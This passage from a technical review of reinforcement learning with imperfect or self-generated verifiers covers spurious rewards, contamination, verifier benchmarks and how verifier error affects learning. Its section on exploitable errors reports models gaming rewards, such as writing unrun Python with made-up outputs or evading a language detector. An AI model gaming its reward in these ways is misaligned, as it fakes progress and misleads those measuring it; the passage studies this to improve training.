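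Training can raise a model's score by teaching it the format a prompt expects. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard formatting for conversations, than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought a model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any training. Format can also affect measurements of a model's verdicts. If an early checkpoint often fails to write "correct" or "incorrect" in the required form, learning the form will raise its measured J. Evaluators can detect this by counting malformed verdicts separately.

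An oracle-rewarded control uses the same model, problems and algorithm, and changes only the reward. When Dash and colleagues used the initial model as the verifier for 200 steps, the solver's IFEval score ended at 73.83 per cent, almost exactly where it began. With IFEval's own rule-based checks as the reward, the same training raised the score to 87.20 per cent. Without this control, the flat result could have meant that the model had nothing left to learn. If J falls equally under both rewards, self-generated feedback did not cause the fall.

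Measuring variation between training runs requires repeating the training, not just sampling repeatedly from one policy. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) runs each training configuration once and acknowledges that its repeated rollouts measure only variation within one policy. Results can differ greatly between training runs. In Zhou's runs with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate inflated in three of five seeds. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with an LLM judge in which five of ten seeds collapsed. If half of all runs collapse, an experiment with three seeds has a one in eight chance of showing no collapse.

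The length of a training run matters for the same reason. In two experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward and true accuracy diverged only at about step 250 in one and step 450 in the other. A 200-step run would have shown improvement in both.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

The random-reward control became important when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The random reward gave each rollout a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. The format reward gave 1 to any answer in the required box, and the incorrect-label reward gave 1 only to answers that matched a known wrong answer. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training, which ran for 300 steps.

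| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly barely changed or got worse with the random, format and incorrect-label rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family. They say that many experiments, including the original ones by Zuo and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues, centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

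Random rewards favour no answer over another, so their average effect should be zero. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Under random rewards, the average update pushes a token's probability up if it has fallen below the lower limit, and down if it has risen above the upper one. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be pushed up. Training therefore raises the probability of tokens the model was already likely to write.

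Shao and colleagues identify one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes Python code as part of its reasoning without running it. The model's answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. This increase explains only part of the 21-point gain in accuracy. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90 per cent would have added about 8 points.

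Wu and colleagues instead propose that the model's training data contained the test problems, which is known as contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

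This is good evidence that MATH-500 is unreliable for measuring Qwen2.5's progress, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect. The arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in type as well as novelty, and the clipping argument applies to any answer a model is already likely to give, memorised or not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that these rewards activate memorised answers. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from spurious rewards for a Llama model on two tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, where the model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the influence of the starting model by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, which neither the rollouts nor the rewards could explain.

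In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. A solver's gain on a familiar benchmark is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of its feedback. Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards. If the effects add, at most those 5.7 points came from the information in the votes. A gain also does not establish that J was positive. The incorrect-label reward accepted some wrong answers and no correct ones, so its J was negative, but the model still gained 24.1 points. Rewarding true answers had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, a competition set written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy on that set by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

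## Tasks and benchmarks used for the measurement

A checkpoint grid needs thousands of labelled answers, problems the model has not seen before, and enough right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty. Few existing question sets meet all these requirements, but a program that generates problems can.

### Generated tasks

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library of more than 100 problem generators, each with a program that checks answers. The subjects include algebra, geometry, graph problems, logic and games. Each generator has difficulty settings, such as the number of nodes in a graph, the degree of a polynomial or the length of a word. Other settings change only the presentation, such as variable names.

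The example on PyPI's *reasoning-gym* page creates ten leg-counting problems from the seed 42. The seed fixes the program's random choices, so everyone who uses it gets the same problems. Suppose one problem is to find the total number of legs on three spiders, two deer and a sea slug. The generator chose the animals, so it can compute the answer, 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 0 = 32, and store it with the question. If the solver answers 30, the library's scoring function compares 30 with 32 and marks the answer wrong. To measure self-verification, a researcher then shows the model the question and the answer 30 and asks whether the answer is correct. A verdict of "correct" counts towards the false-positive rate.

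Newly generated problems address the contamination that makes MATH-500 unreliable for Qwen2.5 models, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that did not exist when it was trained. Some settings must eventually produce repeats, such as spelling three-letter English words backwards, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two generated instances are identical. A model may also be familiar with the type of problem, because the library is public and the model's developer may have trained it on thousands of problems from the same generator.

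An exact check labels answers with little effort, so a full grid requires little more than the computing time for the answers and verdicts. A researcher can set the difficulty so that the solver is right about half the time, which gives similar numbers of right and wrong answers for estimating TPR and FPR. The difficulty settings also divide the problems into strata that stay fixed as the model changes.

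Difficulty levels are not comparable across tasks, however. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, fell by 71.9 points on code, 33.8 on graphs and 33.1 on geometry. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by similar amounts on code and graphs but by only 11.8 points on geometry. Harder geometry settings therefore affected o3-mini much more than DeepSeek-R1, so a comparison of verifiers should separate results by task as well as by difficulty level.

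Stojanovski and colleagues used the library for ordinary RLVR, with the checking programs supplying the reward. Their results show what an oracle-rewarded control can achieve on these tasks, but are not direct evidence about self-generated feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra and by 6.3 points in arithmetic, where the model already scored 89.7 per cent. In games it rose from 0 to 3.3 per cent. That is about five correct answers in 150 (three runs on 50 problems), too few to conclude that training created a new ability.

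The reward curves from the cross-domain runs reflect formatting as well as correctness. A correct answer earned 1.0 and correct formatting earned another 0.2, and the reward jumped early as the model learned the format. The evaluation tables leave out the formatting reward.

It is unclear how far results on generated tasks apply to other tasks. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1. A related Qwen2.5 model improved on MATH problems even when trained with random rewards, so the larger gain is weak evidence of transfer.

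### Knights and Knaves

Knights and Knaves is a family of logic puzzles about people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. For example, suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are both knights". Each of them could be a knight or a knave, so there are four possible answers.

| Ann | Ben | Ann's statement | Ben's statement | Consistent? |
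|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, because a knight has lied |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, because a knight has lied |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, because a knave has told the truth |

Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. The number of possibilities doubles with each extra person, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight, so the number of people is a natural way to set the difficulty. A program can still test all 256 almost instantly and confirm that exactly one is consistent.

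*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses these puzzles to study models that learn only from their own verdicts. It trains models on puzzles with two or three people and tests them on puzzles with two to eight. Before training, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved 62.0 per cent of puzzles with two or three people, 31.0 per cent with four or five, and 10.3 per cent with six to eight. This range leaves room for improvement and lets researchers test whether feedback learned on easy puzzles remains accurate on harder ones. In a control, exact labels replaced the model's own verdicts. One round of training on its own verdicts made the model's later verdicts on the training puzzles more accurate.

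A solver that guesses gets a two-person puzzle right a quarter of the time and an eight-person puzzle right 0.4 per cent of the time. Some answers to small puzzles that the oracle labels as correct will therefore come from faulty reasoning. Qi and colleagues score an answer as correct only if every person's role is right, which keeps the chance rate as low as the puzzle allows.

Each Knights and Knaves puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and the rules of inference never change, so the puzzles do not test verdicts on questions that are ambiguous or require factual knowledge.

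### Environments that adapt to the solver

If a solver learns to solve every leg-counting problem, its rollouts all earn the same reward and training on the task stalls. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 400 generated tasks whose difficulty rises during training. Each task, called an environment, consists of a question template, a problem generator and a verifier program.

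An environment draws each new problem from a random difficulty level in the range from ℓ to h, both of which start at 0. Once the program has counted enough rollouts at level h, it raises h by 1 if at least 90 per cent were correct, then restarts the count. The range has a maximum width. If that maximum is four levels and h rises from 6 to 7, ℓ rises from 3 to 4 and the easiest problems drop out. Each environment adjusts separately, so a model can be sorting long arrays while its Sudoku grids are still small.

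Zeng and colleagues measured the effect by the share of prompts whose rollouts earn different rewards. The adaptive range kept this share higher than any fixed range they tried. Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power.

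Adaptive difficulty makes checkpoints hard to compare. Training accuracy can stay flat while the solver improves, because the problems become harder whenever it does well. A verifier's FPR can rise for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by using the adaptive range only for training and testing every checkpoint on the same stored problems. Zeng and colleagues did this for solvers by holding back 50 environments and drawing 50 problems from each. A researcher could also have the model judge its own answers to these 2,500 problems, to test whether better verification carries over to task types absent from training.

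The schedule also depends on accurate labels. If a model's own verdicts replaced the verifier program's and the model accepted every answer, measured accuracy would be 100 per cent at each level, and the difficulty would keep rising even if the solver did not improve.

### Checking an answer and solving the problem again

A program can check answers reliably either because it can run code that the language model cannot run or because the answers are inherently easier to check than to find. Zeng and colleagues use both advantages when they build environments. A model that judges its own answers without tools can use only the second.

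| Task | How to check a proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | Test each statement once against the proposed roles |
| Sudoku | Look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box |
| Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point of a graph exactly once | Confirm that every step follows an edge and that no point is missing or repeated |
| Finding a function from its derivative | Differentiate the answer and compare |
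| Countdown, reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers | Carry out the arithmetic |
| Leg counting | Count again |
| Counting the permutations that satisfy a condition | Count again |

To find a function whose derivative is x cos x, the solver needs a technique such as integration by parts, which gives x sin x + cos x. The verifier only has to differentiate that answer, which gives sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x. Zeng and colleagues avoid solving the problem by starting with the function and differentiating it to make the question. They make Sudoku puzzles similarly, by hiding cells of a completed grid, and check the result against the rules.

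If a model counts six legs on a spider when it solves a leg-counting problem, it will probably make the same mistake when it verifies the answer. High self-verification accuracy on such a task mainly shows that the model can solve the problem a second time. A fair test of whether checking itself has improved therefore needs tasks where checking an answer is a different operation from finding it.

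The difference in difficulty is a matter of degree. Some quick checks can reject an answer but cannot confirm one. For 17 × 24, adding up digits repeatedly reduces the factors to 8 and 6 and their product to 3. The wrong answer 398 reduces to 2, so the check rules it out, but the wrong answer 417 also reduces to 3 and passes. Other checks are simple for a program but hard for a language model. Reading a Sudoku grid written as text requires tracking rows, columns and boxes across many lines, and even the best model that Stojanovski and colleagues tested scored below 50 per cent on their games and on their tasks involving visual patterns.

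Another problem is that some tasks have several correct answers. In Countdown, (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 both reach 24, and PyPI also lists Rubik's Cube among the tasks with many correct solutions. A checking program accepts every correct solution, but a majority vote that compares the text of answers would count them separately, so a common wrong answer could get the most votes. These tasks are therefore better suited to measuring explicit verdicts than majority voting.

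### Mathematics problems with reference answers

Most experiments on self-generated feedback use mathematics problems that people wrote. The four best-known sets differ in size and purpose.

- **GSM8K** has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems at grade-school level, each solvable in a few steps of arithmetic.
- **MATH** has 12,500 problems from school competitions, divided into five levels of difficulty.
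- **DAPO-Math-17K** is a training set of about 17,000 competition problems. Its compilers rewrote questions so that every answer is an integer.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

Researchers can track the accuracy of self-generated feedback at each training step by comparing every vote or verdict with the training set's reference answers, even if the model never sees those answers. Integer answers make the comparison more reliable because the checking program doesn't have to match different forms of the same answer.

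Contamination is hardest to rule out for older benchmarks, whose problems and solutions have been online for years. A new AIME exam avoids contamination only for models trained before the exam was given. AIME 2025 was new to the Qwen2.5 models in the random-reward experiments, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen it.

AIME is also small. With one attempt at each of 30 problems and an accuracy of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±18 percentage points. More attempts per problem reduce the randomness of sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. If a solver always gets 27 problems right, all of its wrong answers come from the other three, so the estimate of the false positive rate (FPR) is based on only three problems, however many answers the researcher collects.

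Larger test sets give more precise estimates, but still not precise enough to support some claims. On GSM8K, Stojanovski and colleagues report gains of 0.5 points for both of their models, but the standard error on each score is about 1.2 points, so the results are compatible with no gain.

Checking only against a reference answer also misses faulty reasoning behind a correct result. If 20 of 200 solutions with the right answer contain a serious error, a verifier that rejects only those 20 gets a TPR of 0.90, while one that accepts all 200 gets 1.00. Improving a model's ability to find flaws could therefore lower its measured accuracy, which is one reason to label individual steps.

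### Benchmarks for verifiers

Verifier benchmarks supply both problems and answers. The model under test only judges the answers, and its score depends on how well its judgements match stored labels. Six of these benchmarks cover most forms of feedback.

| Benchmark | What the verifier decides | Source of the labels | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Which of four responses is best, in most categories | Programs, language models and people, depending on the category | 25% |
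| JudgeBench | Which of two responses is correct | Answer keys and program tests | 50% for one comparison |
| ProcessBench | Which step of a solution contains the first error, if any | Human experts | No single value |
| VerifyBench | Whether an answer matches a reference answer | Human annotators | 50% on the balanced set |
| Hard2Verify | Whether each step of a solution is correct | Human experts | 50% balanced accuracy |
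| IMO-GradingBench | Which of four grades a proof deserves | Human experts | 25% |

RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, covers subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and instruction-following. A verifier is given one good response and three worse ones, and has to score the good one above all three. This is closer to choosing the best of several rollouts than comparing two responses would be.

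JudgeBench (2024) pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that a judge cannot succeed by preferring one model's style. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit for always picking the first answer. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored about 57 per cent on 350 pairs of its own answers, so this result measures self-verification, which is unusual for a verifier benchmark. It suggests that a model that can answer a problem correctly may still be barely able to tell that answer from its own wrong one.

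For ProcessBench, also from 2024, experts located the first error in solutions to 3,400 mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a verifier that never finds an error scores 0. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9. That was already close to the maximum of 100, and language models have improved greatly since.

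VerifyBench (2025) measures a narrower skill. The verifier sees a reference answer along with the response and has to recognise whether the two mean the same thing. This matters in RLVR, where rule-based checkers reject correct answers written in a different form. Self-verification is harder because there is no reference, so a model can score well on VerifyBench and still be completely unable to judge answers to an unsolved problem. Another 2025 benchmark, on reasoning in mathematics and the sciences, has the same name, so readers can compare scores only if the full title is given.

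Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, both from late 2025, use much harder material. Salesforce researchers built Hard2Verify from frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. IMO-GradingBench is the grading part of Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, named after the International Mathematical Olympiad. It contains 1,000 human-marked proofs, and the verifier gives each one of four grades without seeing a reference solution. Matching the exact grade is demanding, because a verifier that grades an almost complete proof as "correct" gets no more credit than one that grades it as worthless. Measuring the distance between the verifier's mark and the human mark would distinguish those two mistakes.

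All of these benchmarks are of limited use for the bootstrapping question because their answers are fixed and usually come from a different model. So testing each checkpoint on ProcessBench fills in one column of the checkpoint grid but none of the diagonal, where each checkpoint judges its own answers. The benchmark score could therefore rise without any improvement in self-verification.

After further training, even the JudgeBench pairs that a model wrote itself count as another model's answers. Researchers can keep the problems and collect new answers from each checkpoint, which takes little work when a program labels the answers but far more when experts do. At 500 hours per batch, relabelling Hard2Verify for 16 checkpoints would take 8,000 hours. The most detailed human labels are therefore available mainly for old answers, while labels for a model's current answers mostly cover only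 whether the final result is right.

### What each test bed can and cannot show

| Test bed | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Verdict accuracy on new problems, by task and difficulty | Whether the result extends to questions without an exact check |
| Knights and Knaves | Whether verification learned on small puzzles extends to large ones | Verification that needs outside knowledge |
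| RLVE environments | Learning as difficulty rises, and transfer to held-out tasks | Change in accuracy, if the test problems also adapt |
| GSM8K and MATH | Final-answer accuracy on familiar types of problem, with fairly small sampling error | Genuine improvement, if training data included the problems |
| DAPO-Math-17K | Accuracy of votes and verdicts during training | Accuracy on problems outside the training set |
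| Recent AIME papers | Performance on difficult problems that are new to the model | Small changes in solver or verifier accuracy |
| RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench | Ability to choose the better of several given responses | Ability to reject every response when all are wrong |
| ProcessBench and Hard2Verify | Ability to find errors in given reasoning | Ability to find errors in the current solver's reasoning, without new labels |
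| VerifyBench | Ability to match an answer to a reference | Ability to judge an answer without a reference |
| IMO-GradingBench | Agreement with experts on the quality of given proofs | Whether a model grades its own new proofs as accurately |

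## How much error learning tolerates

The lenient verifier in the running example gives 73 per cent of its rewards to wrong answers. Training on those rewards can still improve the solver, because the direction of learning depends on whether a correct answer earns more on average than a wrong one, and here it does.

### From J to the direction of learning

Assume first that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR. The difference is TPR − FPR, which is J. Subtracting the average reward s gives the expected advantages:

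correct answer: TPR − s = (1 − a) × J

wrong answer: FPR − s = −a × J

At a solver accuracy of 0.2, these are +0.24 and −0.06 for the lenient verifier, compared with +0.8 and −0.2 for a perfect one. The verifier's errors shrink the learning signal to 30 per cent of its full size but do not reverse it.

*Rate or Fate?* follows this signal through a GRPO run on a single problem. Let p be the probability that the solver answers the problem wrongly. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(s(1 − s)), the gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ. With a learning rate η, p then changes at the rate

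dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the update needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when training adjusts the score behind it. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome:

- **J above 0:** wrong answers die out.
- **J equal to 0:** accuracy has no systematic direction and only drifts.
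- **J below 0:** wrong answers take over.

The size of J affects how fast the model learns. If training with a perfect verifier takes 100 steps to raise accuracy on a problem from 20 to 80 per cent, the equation gives these step counts for other verifiers.

| TPR | FPR | J | Steps from 20 to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 213 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 310 |
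| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 310 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1,090 |

The lenient and strict verifiers, in the third and fourth rows, take the same time overall. The strict one is about 29 per cent faster at the start, when it accepts few answers and σ is small, and the lenient one is faster near the end.

*Rate or Fate?* tests the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran the tests for each rollout and flipped some of the results at random to produce a chosen J. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems before training. After 1,410 updates, its average over five runs was 20.8 per cent at J = 1, 18.6 at J = 0.7, 13.4 at J = 0 and 0.16 at J = −0.1.

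At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 per cent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when all were false positives. The paper links this difference to its formulas for the last stage of convergence, but those formulas predict the opposite, faster learning without false negatives. The drift equation fits the result better, since at 12.8 per cent accuracy it predicts learning more than twice as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when all are false positives.

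The equation is less accurate when J is negative. At J = −0.1, it predicts that accuracy will initially change at about a fifteenth of the rate at J = 1, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. One possible cause is that answers over the length limit earned 0 even if they were on the way to being correct, which would have lowered J further.

The "fate" in the title is the claim that every verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy. The runs ended too early to test this, while accuracy was still higher for verifiers with higher J. In theory, the claim fails if training penalizes moving away from the original model, as many recipes do. Final accuracy then depends on J, however long training runs.

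### Random errors with the same J

Two verifiers with the same J can still have different effects if their errors cluster differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. In one version, they chose groups of rollouts at random and inverted every test result in them. When they inverted up to 20 per cent of groups, the average reward late in training was within 1 point of the error-free run. It was 2 points lower than the error-free run at 30 per cent, and fell substantially at 40 per cent, where J is still 0.2. These estimates are imprecise. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

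Inverting the rewards of single rollouts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups. At a rate of 10 per cent, for which J is 0.8 in both versions, the best validation reward averaged 0.864 over two runs with single rollouts inverted, compared with 0.891 over six runs with whole groups inverted and 0.900 without errors. Inverting a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so at this rate 80 per cent of the correct signal remains on average. Inverting one rollout also changes the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the advantages of the others in its group.

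Tolerance for error also depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points on MATH-500 when 40 per cent of questions had flipped rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is 0.4. Contamination may have inflated the Qwen result, but it can't explain the Llama collapse. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee successful learning, even when the errors are random.

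### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or answer, such as its format or a particular word, so a solver can learn to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira and colleagues tested this with decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one such error at a time to an otherwise exact checking program. They adjusted the difficulty so that the models started at about 20 per cent accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps, then tested it on 500 new problems with exact checking.

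| Error in the training reward | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy (%) | OLMo3-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
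| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last row contradicts the rule that a positive J leads to learning. This verifier accepts every correct answer, so TPR is 1 and J cannot fall below 0, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The rule fails because J averages over all wrong answers. A wrong answer containing "python" gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes such answers more common even while most other wrong answers get no reward. The models learned to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and then state an arbitrary number as its output.

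"Certainly" did less harm because a model can open with that word and still do the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measured how compatible a trigger is with correct answers by its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under exact checking. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases.

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
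|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany correct work become more common as correct work does, and accuracy levels off once nearly every answer earns the reward. A phrase that accompanies poor work can disappear if it is rare at first, because correct answers without it replace the answers that contain it. If the phrase is common at first, the model may learn to produce it instead of solving the problem. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions.

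The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. "Reason step by" appeared in only 12.8 per cent of initial answers, so J must have started above 0.8, yet the run collapsed. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English. This initially excluded nearly all correct answers, which puts J close to 0, but both models improved after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that stopped the language detector from classifying its answers as English.

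Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, which halved the range of accepted errors. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimation. For a true value of 79.637 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the two-sided range is centred on the right answer, while a range that extends only upwards is centred on about 83.6. A model that learns to answer near the middle of that range, where its answers are most likely to be accepted, will overestimate.

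Occasional accurate rewards helped in some cases. When the exact checker was used on every tenth step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required the checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments isolate the cause well because they change only the error. The main patterns recurred across three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model never discovered the trigger "python". The results show that a small error can ruin training, but they don't measure how often the errors of real verifiers do so.

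### Errors in real test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), whose main analysis was preregistered, offers some evidence on real errors. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems in two versions, one using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 additional tests per problem from an extended version of the benchmark. Before training, 15.3 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. These errors are systematic, because the same weak test accepts the same wrong program every time.

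After 400 steps and five seeds per version, the model trained on the weak tests was only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed roughly constant, at 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. This share also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families, though one of those checks could easily have missed a rise of four points.

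The models had little to exploit that worked across problems, unlike "python", which earned a reward on every problem. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a mistake only on that problem. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs as the trained ones, and for the weakness that rewarded the largest amount of wrong code, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

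This is good evidence that moderate natural errors need not grow, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. Training improved accuracy on new problems by less than 3 points in either version, so a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the benefit. On inspection, only 48 per cent of the apparent false positives were wrong programs, and many of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty. The models were small, the programs were short, and the verifier was a fixed set of tests.

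Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish three kinds of error in the studies they review. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the solver cannot exploit gradually reduce accuracy or have bounded effects. False positives that the solver can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and several central results each come from a single random seed.

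### When the verifier is the model in training

With self-generated feedback, the solver and verifier tend to make the same mistakes, so false positives concentrate on the solver's most common wrong answers. The invented example below has ten rollouts on 17 × 24 and a positive J.

| Answer | Rollouts | Chance of acceptance | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 3 | 0.8 | +0.09 |
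| 398 | 5 | 0.9 | +0.19 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |

FPR averages 0.67 over the seven wrong answers, so J is 0.13. Training raises accuracy at first, because 408, the correct answer, gains some of the probability that six of the wrong answers lose. The seventh, 398, gains more. Once only 408 and 398 remain, FPR is 0.9 and J is −0.1, so accuracy falls even though the verifier's error rate on each answer hasn't changed.

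Experiments support the concern about correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. A correction designed for random errors failed even when it used the true error rates.

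Zhang also tested how well strong models recognise wrong programs that pass weak tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguished wrong programs from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.62 when judging its own programs and 0.89 when judging those of the small Qwen model. A second strong model did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so strong solvers' errors may be harder to recognise regardless of which model judges them. The test was too imprecise to rule out that judging its own programs also affected DeepSeek's accuracy.

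TPR and FPR also change with each update to the shared weights. *Rate or Fate?* allows for changing rates, but its equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment, and its experiments keep both rates fixed. If J starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.001 per step, accuracy peaks at step 300, when J reaches zero. If σ stays roughly constant, the next 300 steps erase the gain. Such a fall is realistic. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

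Researchers therefore have to track J throughout training, using the solver's current answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting it at the start and end of a run, which would reveal a decline but not when it began. Calculating J separately for common wrong answers would give an earlier warning. In the invented example, the overall J is positive at the start, but J for the answer 398 alone is already −0.1.

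## Majority vote as reward

In majority-vote training, a single decision, the choice of the pseudo-label, sets the rewards for a whole group of rollouts.

### One step of Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by repeating five steps:

1. Draw 16 problems from the training set, without their answers.
2. Sample 32 rollouts per problem from the current model.
3. Extract the final answer from each rollout and take the commonest one as the pseudo-label. Rollouts without a readable answer do not vote, and a problem with no readable answers drops out of the step.
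4. Give a reward of 1 to each rollout that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
5. Turn the rewards into advantages, update the weights once, and return to step 1 with the new model.

RLVR usually samples about as many rollouts as the vote needs, so the vote requires no extra compute. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same reward. Zuo and colleagues use TTRL to train a model on the same unlabelled questions they then test it on.

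### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

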